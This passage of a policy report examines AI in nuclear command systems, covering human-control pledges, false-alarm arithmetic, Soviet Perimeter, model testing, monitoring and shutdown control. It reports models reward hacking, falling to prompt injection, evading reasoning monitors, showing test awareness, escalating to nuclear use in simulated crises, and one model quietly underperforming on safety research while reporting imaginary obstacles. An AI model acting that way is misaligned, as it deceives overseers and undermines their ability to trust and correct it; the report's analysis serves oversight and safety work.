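| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| US statute, 2024 | Assumed | No | Yes |
| US report, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russian report, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| India, October 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | If "major" | Unclear | If "major" |

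### Approval without control

A person who approves a nuclear strike controls it only if they can find out whether the warning is false, have time to do so and are free to refuse. None of these pledges guarantees a minimum time for the decision or access to evidence that hasn't passed through an AI system. For similar reasons, Kimball says keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient.

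Shanahan's main worry is "false confidence in the information" that reaches leaders. Errors can grow as they pass from one system to the next. Suppose an image model labels some trucks as mobile missile launchers, with a note that the label is uncertain. A language model condenses this and forty other reports into a page and omits the note. A planning tool then uses that page to rank the president's options. A person has approved each product, and each looked reasonable, but the uncertainty about the trucks is no longer recorded. Like Gryazin, Shanahan wants leaders to know when AI has contributed to an assessment, but warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask what effect it had.

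Cold War false alarms show what people need to catch such an error. Seven months after the training tape of November 1979, a failed computer chip caused displays at American command posts to show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. In September 1983, Petrov put the false Soviet warning down to computer error and did not pass it to his superiors. If he had reported it, the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

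In June 1980, the displays made no sense and disagreed with one another, which was the best evidence that the attack was not real. Military planners now want software that resolves such disagreements and gives commanders one consistent picture. Such software is usually an improvement, but in 1980 it could have hidden that evidence.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they became famous after people caught the error. They show that human judgement can work, but not how often it does. It may work less well when people trust the system more. Petrov had good reason to distrust a new system, but a later officer might be less willing to doubt one that had been right for twenty years.

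Shanahan expects automation bias to be worst when time is short, the facts are ambiguous and people are under extreme stress, conditions typical of a nuclear warning. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Liao conceded that researchers lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or escalate a war.

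There is little direct evidence, because nobody can test a warning crew with a nuclear attack it believes is real. The reported failure of human reviewers before the school strike in Minab is probably the closest recent case, although it involved conventional targeting. People can also trust AI too little, and Saltini and Pan (2024) warn in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that operators who distrust a system may hesitate when speed is critical. In a nuclear force, this would threaten the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Officers trained to be sceptical therefore also need some way to tell which warnings to doubt.

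### What one warning is worth

Independent sensors make false warnings rarer and change how much an officer should trust a warning. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in 10 million, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

Over 10 million days there would be one attack and about 1,000 false alarms. A warning would therefore mean about a 0.1 per cent chance that an attack is under way, even though the sensor is right on 99.99 per cent of days. The false alarms would come about 27 years apart, which means many officers would never see one in their careers and would have no practice at recognising it.

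A second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, would repeat only one in 10,000 of the 1,000 false alarms, an average of 0.1 over the whole period. There is a 98 per cent chance that both sensors would detect the one real attack. When both give a warning, the chance of an attack is therefore 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent.

If both sensors instead feed one AI model that misreads them in the same way, all 1,000 false alarms appear confirmed, and the chance of an attack stays near 0.1 per cent. In both cases the officer sees two sensors agree and cannot tell from the screen whether that chance is 91 per cent or 0.1 per cent. A human in the loop who approves retaliation in the second case will almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake.

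Even a partial overlap in errors can cause trouble. If one in 100 false alarms appears on both sensors, there will be ten confirmed false alarms for each real attack, and the share of confirmed alarms that are real falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. A small shared weakness, such as a common software library or set of training data, can therefore remove most of the protection a second sensor provides.

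The same arithmetic also supports some uses of AI. Suppose separate software on each sensor cut that sensor's false alarms to one day in 100,000. Two independent warnings would then mean a 99.9 per cent chance of attack. The applications Agahi describes, such as filtering out false missile tracks and spotting faulty equipment, could help a great deal if engineers kept them separate for each sensor.

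The results above all depend on the initial estimate of one in 10 million for the daily chance of attack. In a severe crisis that chance might be one in 1,000, and a single warning from one sensor would then mean a 91 per cent chance that the attack was real. Agahi notes that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires an understanding of the political and military context, which AI may lack. The initial estimate reflects that context in the calculation. If an AI system led analysts to mistake a quiet week for a severe crisis, the next false alarm would look like a real attack, even if the sensors were perfectly independent.

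A Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, and its operators fed it mostly information that fitted their belief in American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. VRYAN had no authority over any weapon, so a promise limited to the decision to launch would not have ruled it out. The 2022 pledge covers such a program because it includes the word "informing".

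### The case for automated retaliation

Some strategists think the greater danger is a president who cannot respond at all. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to react, and a surprise attack might kill the president or cut the links to the forces before anyone could give an order. An enemy that believed such an attack would prevent retaliation would have a reason to try it, but killing the president would not prevent an automatic response.

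The argument for automating retaliation is better than its reputation. A leader who is certain that retaliation will follow a real attack can wait when a warning is doubtful, so this automation might protect human judgement elsewhere in the system.

The Soviet Perimeter system came close to this. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system treated this as a sign that the leaders were dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

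Perimeter was less dangerous than a fully automated system because it waited for explosions, which are much harder to mistake than radar tracks, and left the last step to a person. But an accident or a terrorist bomb that also destroyed the communications link could have met both conditions. The officer would then have had to decide alone, with a machine indicating that his government was dead. He would have been a human in the loop, which might be enough to satisfy a promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perimeter fits less well with Russia's 2026 promise of strict oversight by its highest leaders, because it was designed to work without them.

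Perimeter followed fixed rules that its designers could read, but the designers of an AI version built on a learned model might not know what would set it off. Hackers might break into the system even if it had no connection to the internet, as the United States and Israel did when they sabotaged Iran's Natanz nuclear site. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which experienced military officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. A more automated system might have more weaknesses of this kind.

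A state must be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, as Lowther and McGiffin argue. Submarines at sea already make this possible and can wait for hours or days, so spending on reliable communication with them would meet much of the need. The US promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" also rules out a system that fires by itself, even after the president's death.

### The case that only people will start a nuclear war

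The opposite objection is that these pledges guard against something no leader would do. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that politicians do not willingly give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to. It notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorise a launch. It also cites researchers who examined more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects and found none for nuclear decisions.

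Armed forces also have little practical need to automate nuclear strikes. AI is useful for repeatedly finding a mobile drone launcher, hitting it and checking the result, whereas nuclear planners mostly choose large, fixed targets in advance. On this view, the more realistic dangers are the AI arms race, deception and weapons that leave people less time to think. Ballistic missiles have traditionally left 15 to 30 minutes for a decision, but manoeuvring hypersonic weapons may leave fewer than ten. The commentary recommends regulating these weapons before pursuing symbolic measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

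This forecast about the final decision is probably right for most leaders most of the time. It also explains why Biden and Xi could agree so easily. Pledges about AI can still be more than symbolic, because a pledge that covers the steps informing that decision addresses several of the dangers the commentary lists.

The commentary also assumes that a leader would never blindly follow a machine against his own judgement. The harder case is when the machine has shaped that judgement. According to the commentary, leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas raised. If software drafted those ideas, a leader could follow them while sincerely believing they were his own.

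### Automated threats in a survey experiment

A leader who would never let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons might still want a rival to think he had. A threat to use them against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer would not take that into account unless someone programmed it to. Appearing to hand over the decision could therefore work like visibly throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which forces the other driver to swerve.

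Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three British experiments using their hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. Participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon, under either human or automated control. In both versions, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

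The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom saw each nuclear threat. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent did. Automation raised the average estimate of that probability by a further 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 10.9 to 20 per cent.

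This version said outright that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which was rather heavy-handed. The researchers repeated the experiment without that phrase in February 2024, with about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, is the most valuable because its participants were 117 members of parliament. Each MP saw both nuclear threats in random order. They put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at almost the same level for both, 38.5 per cent with the human threat and 39.1 per cent with the automated one. But their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten MPs. On the full seven-point scale, the difference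 was only 0.18 points. The reported p-value was about 0.04, apparently from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

The theory was that automation works by making a threat more believable, but the MPs did not find it so. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a computer, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought it would be easier to justify to voters why they backed down. Both explanations are possible, but they were offered after the fact. The firmer result is that explicit nuclear threats moved opinion more than vague ones in all three experiments, whether or not a machine was involved.

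The scenario also gave the threatening state a large advantage by having Western intelligence confirm that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that it had removed the human from the loop, just as it struggles to prove that it has kept one there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some leaders might see a benefit in automation, but weak evidence that they would get it.

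Members of the public in the first experiment also thought an accidental launch more likely with the automated system, by over 13 percentage points, while MPs saw no significant difference. Public distrust might discourage a government from building such a system, but fear of an accident may also make the threat more frightening and therefore more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect most leaders to refuse such an extreme step, and think the temptation is greatest for a state that is losing a conventional war or fears a strike on its leadership. A promise made in calmer times would be hardest to keep in those conditions.

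### A limit on the outcome

Pledges of human control prescribe a procedure, whereas Saltini and Pan's numerical ceiling on accidental launches would regulate the outcome. American regulators of civil nuclear power have moved from the first approach towards the second. They once required specific safety features without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A major study in 1975 began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. In the commission's example of a performance-based rule, a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but the manufacturer can choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

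Saltini and Pan suggest that governments first agree that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use, then turn this into a figure, such as a chance of accidental launch below one in 10 million per year. The United States and China would begin, and the other nuclear-armed states could join later. Each state could choose its own technology, which suits countries with very different forces and doctrines.

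Engineers would check a system against the limit with an event tree, a diagram that starts with one failure and follows each way it could develop. Saltini and Pan give the example of an AI model that invents threat data. Automatic checks may correct the error. If they do not, operators may find it by going back to the original sensor readings. If the operators also miss it, someone bases a strike recommendation on the false data.

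Hypothetical figures show how much the risk depends on the people in the tree. Suppose a model generates false threat data once a year. Automatic checks miss the error one time in 1,000, operators miss one in 100 of the errors that get past the checks, and leaders act on the resulting advice one time in 100. The combined risk is one in 10 million per year, which is exactly the limit. Now suppose the operators come to trust the automatic checks and miss half of the errors that get past them. The risk rises to one in 200,000 per year, fifty times the limit, even though nobody has changed the software or removed a person from the loop.

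Saltini and Pan admit that these methods are poor at measuring human behaviour and an organisation's safety culture. Civil regulators have the same problem, which is partly why they still require several layers of protection whatever the calculations show. Governments may find that they cannot estimate the risk with any confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. Saltini and Pan think that trying to estimate it would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

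Even a vague promise has some value, because it gives other governments something to ask about, and a state can make it now, without waiting for a method of calculation that may never work. A much better promise would commit the state to keep at least one source of warning that no shared AI model has processed, and to show it to the person who decides. A government could make this promise publicly without revealing how its sensors work. It would still need to know how often its models invent data, and would need the developer's help to find this out for a model bought from a private company.

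## What developers can provide inside nuclear systems

Gryazin asks developers for transparency, testing access, and models that people can monitor and halt. A company that sells a chatbot can provide all of this because the model runs on computers it controls. Inside a nuclear command system, a model would probably run on a classified network with no outside connection, and a contractor might have retrained it first. The military might also download a model with published weights, and the developer might never learn that it was being used in a nuclear system. Developers can still do a great deal, but they have to do nearly all of it before delivery. After that, the operator has to monitor the model, and only the operator should be able to switch it off.

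### Documents that go out of date

Developers usually describe a model in a model card, which summarises what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A datasheet describes the training data, including their sources and biases. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023, thinks both are valuable but not enough for military use. Its report *Responsible by Design* (2025) points out that an armed force also needs to know how a model copes with deliberate deception, and that nobody can publish full documentation for a classified system. Commanders would need qualified staff to explain the documents, since few officers could interpret a page of test scores during an alert.

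Secrecy does little to hinder this duty, because documents can go into a classified network even if nothing may come out. Changes by the contractor are a bigger problem. If a contractor trains the model further on secret radar data, the developer's card no longer describes the model the military is using, and only the contractor can write a new one. GC REAIM recommends keeping an audit trail throughout the system's life that records its settings, training and test data, software patches, outputs, and when people intervened. It also recommends a formal map of who is responsible for what at each stage. Without one, the developer and the contractor could each assume that the other had tested the retrained model.

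An operator using an open-weight model can examine the complete model, which most paying customers cannot do, but has no supplier to warn it of defects. A developer that discovers a defect can publish a notice, but cannot know which users need to read it. GC REAIM asks companies to disclose problems responsibly to their clients, but someone who downloads a free model is not a client. The commission also asks companies to help governments track when a general-purpose model is put to military use. This is close to impossible when anyone can copy the model, though it is feasible when users can reach the model only through the company's own interface.

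### Thirty days with an unreleased model

Outside testers can have different levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, they can only send questions and read the answers. With more access, they can also read the model's step-by-step reasoning. At the highest level, they have the weights and can study what happens inside the model. A nuclear operator needs the fullest access it can get, because answers alone may not show why a model failed.

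The United States now has a voluntary framework for early government access to new AI models, though it was not designed for nuclear forces. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government their most capable new models up to 30 days before release. The order gave agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to take first steps, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for classified benchmarking, meaning government tests whose contents are secret. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says that the order provides for intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms, and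 that the testing may build on existing voluntary agreements between major developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing centre.

This arrangement is encouraging because it lets both parties keep their secrets. The company doesn't have to publish its model, and the government doesn't have to show the company its tests. A nuclear agency could use the same terms.

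But the tests check whether a model could help an attacker. Skadden presents the order as a response to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the existing agreements as focused on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. STRATCOM would need to know how reliably a model interprets warnings, and a model that poses no danger under these tests could still be too unreliable for that job. The order also lets developers and the government choose "trusted partners" for early access, but their purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, which does not obviously include nuclear command.

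Testing before release also comes too early for nuclear use, because it examines the model that the developer built, while the military would use whatever the contractor made from it, perhaps a year later. GC REAIM wants testing as rigorous as for any other safety-critical system, repeated after every significant update. An operator with its own copy on a classified network can do this at any time, provided it has people with the skills. Open weights make testing easiest, but they also let adversaries practise deceiving an exact copy of the model before they try to deceive the real system.

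### Three million trials

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with no failures in *n* trials is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small values of *p*, that is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

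A model that passes 3,000 trials could still fail once in 1,000 uses. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure. If it fails once during those trials, it needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

American design criteria dating from 1968 require that a warhead have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance over its lifetime in normal conditions. Engineers cannot stage the three million accidents needed to check the first limit directly, so they divide the problem into parts. If a warhead has two locks, and each fails in at most one in 1,000 accidents, both will fail in at most one in a million, provided that no single cause can defeat both. Engineers can support each lock's failure rate with about 3,000 tests, or 6,000 in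 total, and then have to show from the physics that the locks are independent.

A learned model cannot be divided into two separate parts that must both fail before it gives a wrong answer, and a second copy would make the same mistakes as the first. But engineers can build this separation into the system around the model. If a model fails once in 1,000 uses, and an independent check without AI misses one in 1,000 of those failures, the whole system fails once in a million uses. On these figures, an ordinary model with a good independent check is much easier to justify than an excellent model alone.

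The main obstacle to running three million trials is finding that many realistic nuclear warnings with known right answers. Testers could generate a million variations on the 1979 training tape, but these would be nothing like a million independent trials, because a model that handled one correctly would probably handle most of the others. Computing power is less of a problem, since completing the trials within the executive order's 30 days would mean running 100,000 a day, or slightly more than one a second, which a large data centre could manage.

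The formula also assumes that testers draw their trials at random from the conditions the model will meet, which nobody can do for nuclear crises. In a real crisis, forces are moving, sensors are failing and leaders are frightened, often in combinations nobody has seen before. Strictly speaking, each update to the model also resets *n* to zero.

Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 model, records more signs of test awareness than in the previous version. Models also exploit mistakes in the tests. The US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, warns that evaluators increasingly have to look for loopholes in their own tasks, because training can teach a model to earn a high score in an unintended way. A perfect test record may therefore be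 poor evidence of how a model will behave in use.

### Models in simulated crises

Simulations are the best available substitute for real crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

Both sides moved simultaneously each turn. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and told only the side responsible that the change was unintended.

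Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, Claude never reached it, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model used any of the eight options for concession or surrender, and the mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

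GPT-5.2's results are most relevant to testing. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of them. A tester who had seen only games without a deadline would have called it cautious. Its opponents also misjudged it. In one game, Gemini's written reasoning cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Since a nuclear warning always comes with a deadline, even a large number of trials without one would be of little use to a nuclear operator.

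These results do not show that a model advising a president would recommend a nuclear strike. There were only 21 games, and they had winners, which rewards boldness. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. All three models are now out of date.

Still, the tendency to escalate has persisted across several generations of models. Rivera and colleagues found it in simpler games in 2024. That same year, according to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models acted more aggressively than national security experts given the same US–China crisis. Payne has published the code for the 2026 games, so a developer could run its newest model through them before offering it for any work related to nuclear planning. Without at least this test, the developer could hardly claim to know how its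 model behaves in a crisis. The military could then repeat the exercise with classified scenarios.

### How often current models cheat

Evidence on the newest models comes from more ordinary work. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

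The lowest of these rates is 8,000 times one in a million. The comparison is rough, because cheating on an office task is a different kind of failure from misreading a radar. But Gray Swan notes that agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent that had 100 a day and cheated at the lowest measured rate would cheat five or six times a week.

The tracker's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, matter more for intelligence work. Intelligence analysts spend much of their time on material written by adversaries, so a model that helps them will routinely process hostile text. Gray Swan's testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time, and an open-weight model from Nvidia 94.3 per cent of the time. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief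 scientist, told reporters that anyone self-hosting such a model will want reasonable alignment built in.

On this evidence, open-weight models are likely to be easier to fool, but the armed forces have practical reasons to use them. They are the easiest kind to install on a disconnected network, and no company can withdraw them or attach conditions, so they avoid contract disputes like the Pentagon's with Anthropic.

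### Monitoring without the developer

Monitoring a model means recording what it reads, writes and does, then having a person or a second program search the record for problems. A commercial developer can do this because its customers' requests pass through its own computers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows why monitoring matters. While using a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that none of the company's existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, and added monitoring that follows each task from start to finish.

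On a disconnected network, the developer loses this chance to learn. It can still supply monitoring software for the operator to run, and it can train cleared staff to interpret the alerts. GC REAIM recommends reporting systems that record malfunctions and attacks as they happen and afterwards. If the operator shares none of these reports, the developer cannot correct the faults they describe, and the next version may have them too. A government could describe an error to the developer without sharing the secret data that produced it, and has good reason to do so. A contractor that alters the model also has to check that the monitor still works on the altered version. With open weights, the operator has to find or build its own monitor.

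Even good monitors miss some misconduct. Britain's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to review models' reasoning and actions in its security tests, and compared the results with cases of cheating that people had identified, but it still treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST also warns that its own review tool may miss cases, although people confirmed every instance of successful cheating the tool reported. Asking models about their conduct doesn't solve the problem either. All five models in the British tests cheated, and when they were asked about it later, their answers described the conduct as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

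Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. OpenAI found that, under adversarial conditions, models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to try to evade them. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

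A fault that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 would be especially troublesome in nuclear work. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned sound solutions and reported imaginary obstacles when they gave it safety research. They then took identical code and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that the same task looked like safety research in one version and ordinary capabilities research in the other. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers excluded every case where the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. They found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct research, and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most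 of the sessions in which staff first noticed the problem, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

OpenAI was not testing nuclear work, but such work could easily raise similar doubts in a model trained not to help with mass killing. The crew would notice an open refusal and could use something else, but if the model quietly did worse work, they would be relying on a poor assessment. OpenAI found that the gap grew by half when researchers told the model to be careful, an instruction a nuclear operator would surely give. It also found essentially no gap in the previous model, so an operator that had tested that model and then upgraded would have acquired the fault without knowing.

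The disclosure also shows how transparency can help nuclear agencies. OpenAI published its method along with the result, so an agency could repeat the test by giving a model the same technical task with and without nuclear labels and comparing the work.

### Who holds the stop

A halt can be a switch that cuts the power, or a program that suspends a model when its behaviour looks wrong. Developers are building the second kind into their commercial services. OpenAI says that its safeguards for Astra include monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. Bensinger reports that the company has told two members of Congress it is developing "automated shutdown capabilities". OpenAI concedes that its extra security checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". This is a reasonable trade-off for most customers, because a mistaken stop delays their work by an afternoon.

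In a nuclear warning system, a mistaken stop threatens the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Suppose the system stops by mistake once every 1,000 hours and the crew needs half an hour to restore it. It would be down for about four hours a year. That might be tolerable if the stops came at random, but an enemy that learned how to trigger them could choose when the system went down.

A stop controlled by the company makes this worse. To use it, the company would need a connection into the classified network, which would also give attackers a way in. Alternatively, it could supply a licence that expires unless renewed, but the licence might run out during a war. The company would also have to decide without seeing what the model was doing or what depended on it. Anyone who controlled or threatened the company, including its home government, would have some control over the customer's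 warning system, which is the most serious form of the British fear of an American "kill switch".

If a civil nuclear reactor behaves strangely, its operators can drop the control rods and stop the chain reaction. The fuel still needs cooling, but the reactor is almost always safer than before. A nuclear weapons command system has no comparable safe state. Switching off its warning software leaves the government less able to detect an attack, and in a crisis the shutdown might itself look like the start of one.

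The operator should therefore control the stop. This leaves the developer little to do under the fourth duty, because an operator that can cut the power itself needs nothing further from the company. The developer should still build a model that stops cleanly, and it should tell the operator which signs should prompt a stop. The switch should be outside the model's reach, and installing a physical one is the contractor's job. Pachocki called it "very valid" to worry that models might disable their monitors, and the same worry applies to a stop that is only software.

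The contractor also has to decide what the rest of the system does when the model stops producing output. If downstream software interprets missing output as a sign that there is no threat, shutting off the model could hide an attack. If the software keeps displaying the last output, a false warning could stay on the screen after the crew has switched off the model that produced it.

A developer that discovers a severe defect after delivery can warn the operator, and it should have a cleared channel for doing so at any hour. Even though the operator might ignore the warning, the developer should not be able to switch off part of a state's nuclear warning system whenever it chose, because that power would be more dangerous than most defects.

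### Carrying on without the AI

Being able to stop an AI system is only useful if the crew can manage without it. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, argues that AI is most beneficial in narrow functions with oversight and redundancy built in, so that the wider system still works if the AI fails. This is also one of Lin's six conditions for a less risky use of AI.

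The redundant system could wait in reserve or run all the time. A reserve is cheaper, but when the main system fails, the crew has to switch to a procedure they may not have used for months. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that people who rely on automation would lose their skills and panic if it failed. GC REAIM recommends set procedures for malfunctions and training to counter this loss of skill.

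For early warning, it is better to run the model and the older rule-based software together all the time. The older software would process the same sensor data and show its result beside the model's. If the crew stopped the model, the older software's result would already be on the screen. The crew could also see from a disagreement between the two that something was wrong, as with the conflicting displays in June 1980. As independent checks, the two are less likely to be wrong together than either is alone, provided that the older software takes its data directly from the sensors and not from the model.

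Running the older software alongside the model has drawbacks. The older software will probably raise more false alarms, and if the crew learns to side with the model every time, the second system will no longer serve as a check. The military also has to maintain both systems, and will be tempted to retire the older one after a few years without problems.

Some uses of AI have no fallback. If Michael is right that a person could not tell warheads from decoys in a 90-second attack, switching off the AI in a missile shield would disable much of the shield. A government might accept having no fallback for interceptors, but should not accept it for the warnings that inform a decision to retaliate.

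A government can test whether its crews can manage without the AI by switching it off in unannounced drills and timing how long they take to reach a sound assessment. If they take longer than a missile takes to arrive, they are too slow to serve as a fallback, and operators will be afraid to switch the AI off.

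## What international bodies can require and check

A government can run these drills in private and keep the results secret. Other countries have an interest in the results because a mistaken launch could kill their people too, but no international body has a right to see the results. The table shows what each of the main bodies could do about AI in nuclear command.

| Body | Can it bind nuclear-armed states? | Can it inspect them? |
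|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes | Yes, by creating an inspectorate, as it did for Iraq |
| UN General Assembly | No | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference | Only politically | No |
| P5 process | Only politically | No |
| Nuclear ban treaty conference | No, because none has joined | No |
| Military AI summits | No | No |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Only through agreements they have signed | Yes, but nuclear material, not command systems |

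### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council is the only one of these bodies that can order a state to do something it has not agreed to. In 2004 it required every country to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. But its five permanent members (the P5) are also the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, and any of them can veto a rule on AI in nuclear command. The Council could impose such a rule on the other four nuclear-armed states if no permanent member objected, but North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons despite twenty years of Council sanctions.

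The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council on the risks of AI on 23 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the American representative rejected both global governance of AI and moving responsibility to international organisations, while China wanted limits and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view would help some large powers keep a technological monopoly. Because these two veto-holders disagree so widely, the Council is more likely to hold discussions than to issue orders.

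### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The General Assembly can only make recommendations to states, but any state can propose one and none can veto it. In 2025 Mexico proposed the first on AI in nuclear command. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
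2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that these systems will stay under human control and will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and without harming national security, how they put this into practice.
3. It stresses the need to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing forums.
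4. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The first paragraph goes further than most national pledges because it covers the whole command system, not only the decision to fire. The second may not apply to every nuclear-armed country. The NPT uses "nuclear-weapon State" only for the five recognised powers, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could each say the request was not addressed to them.

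Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

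### Why states opposed it

Cost can't have been the reason, since Mexico's delegate told the committee that the resolution would need no money and create no new mechanism or process (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025, an automatically generated record).

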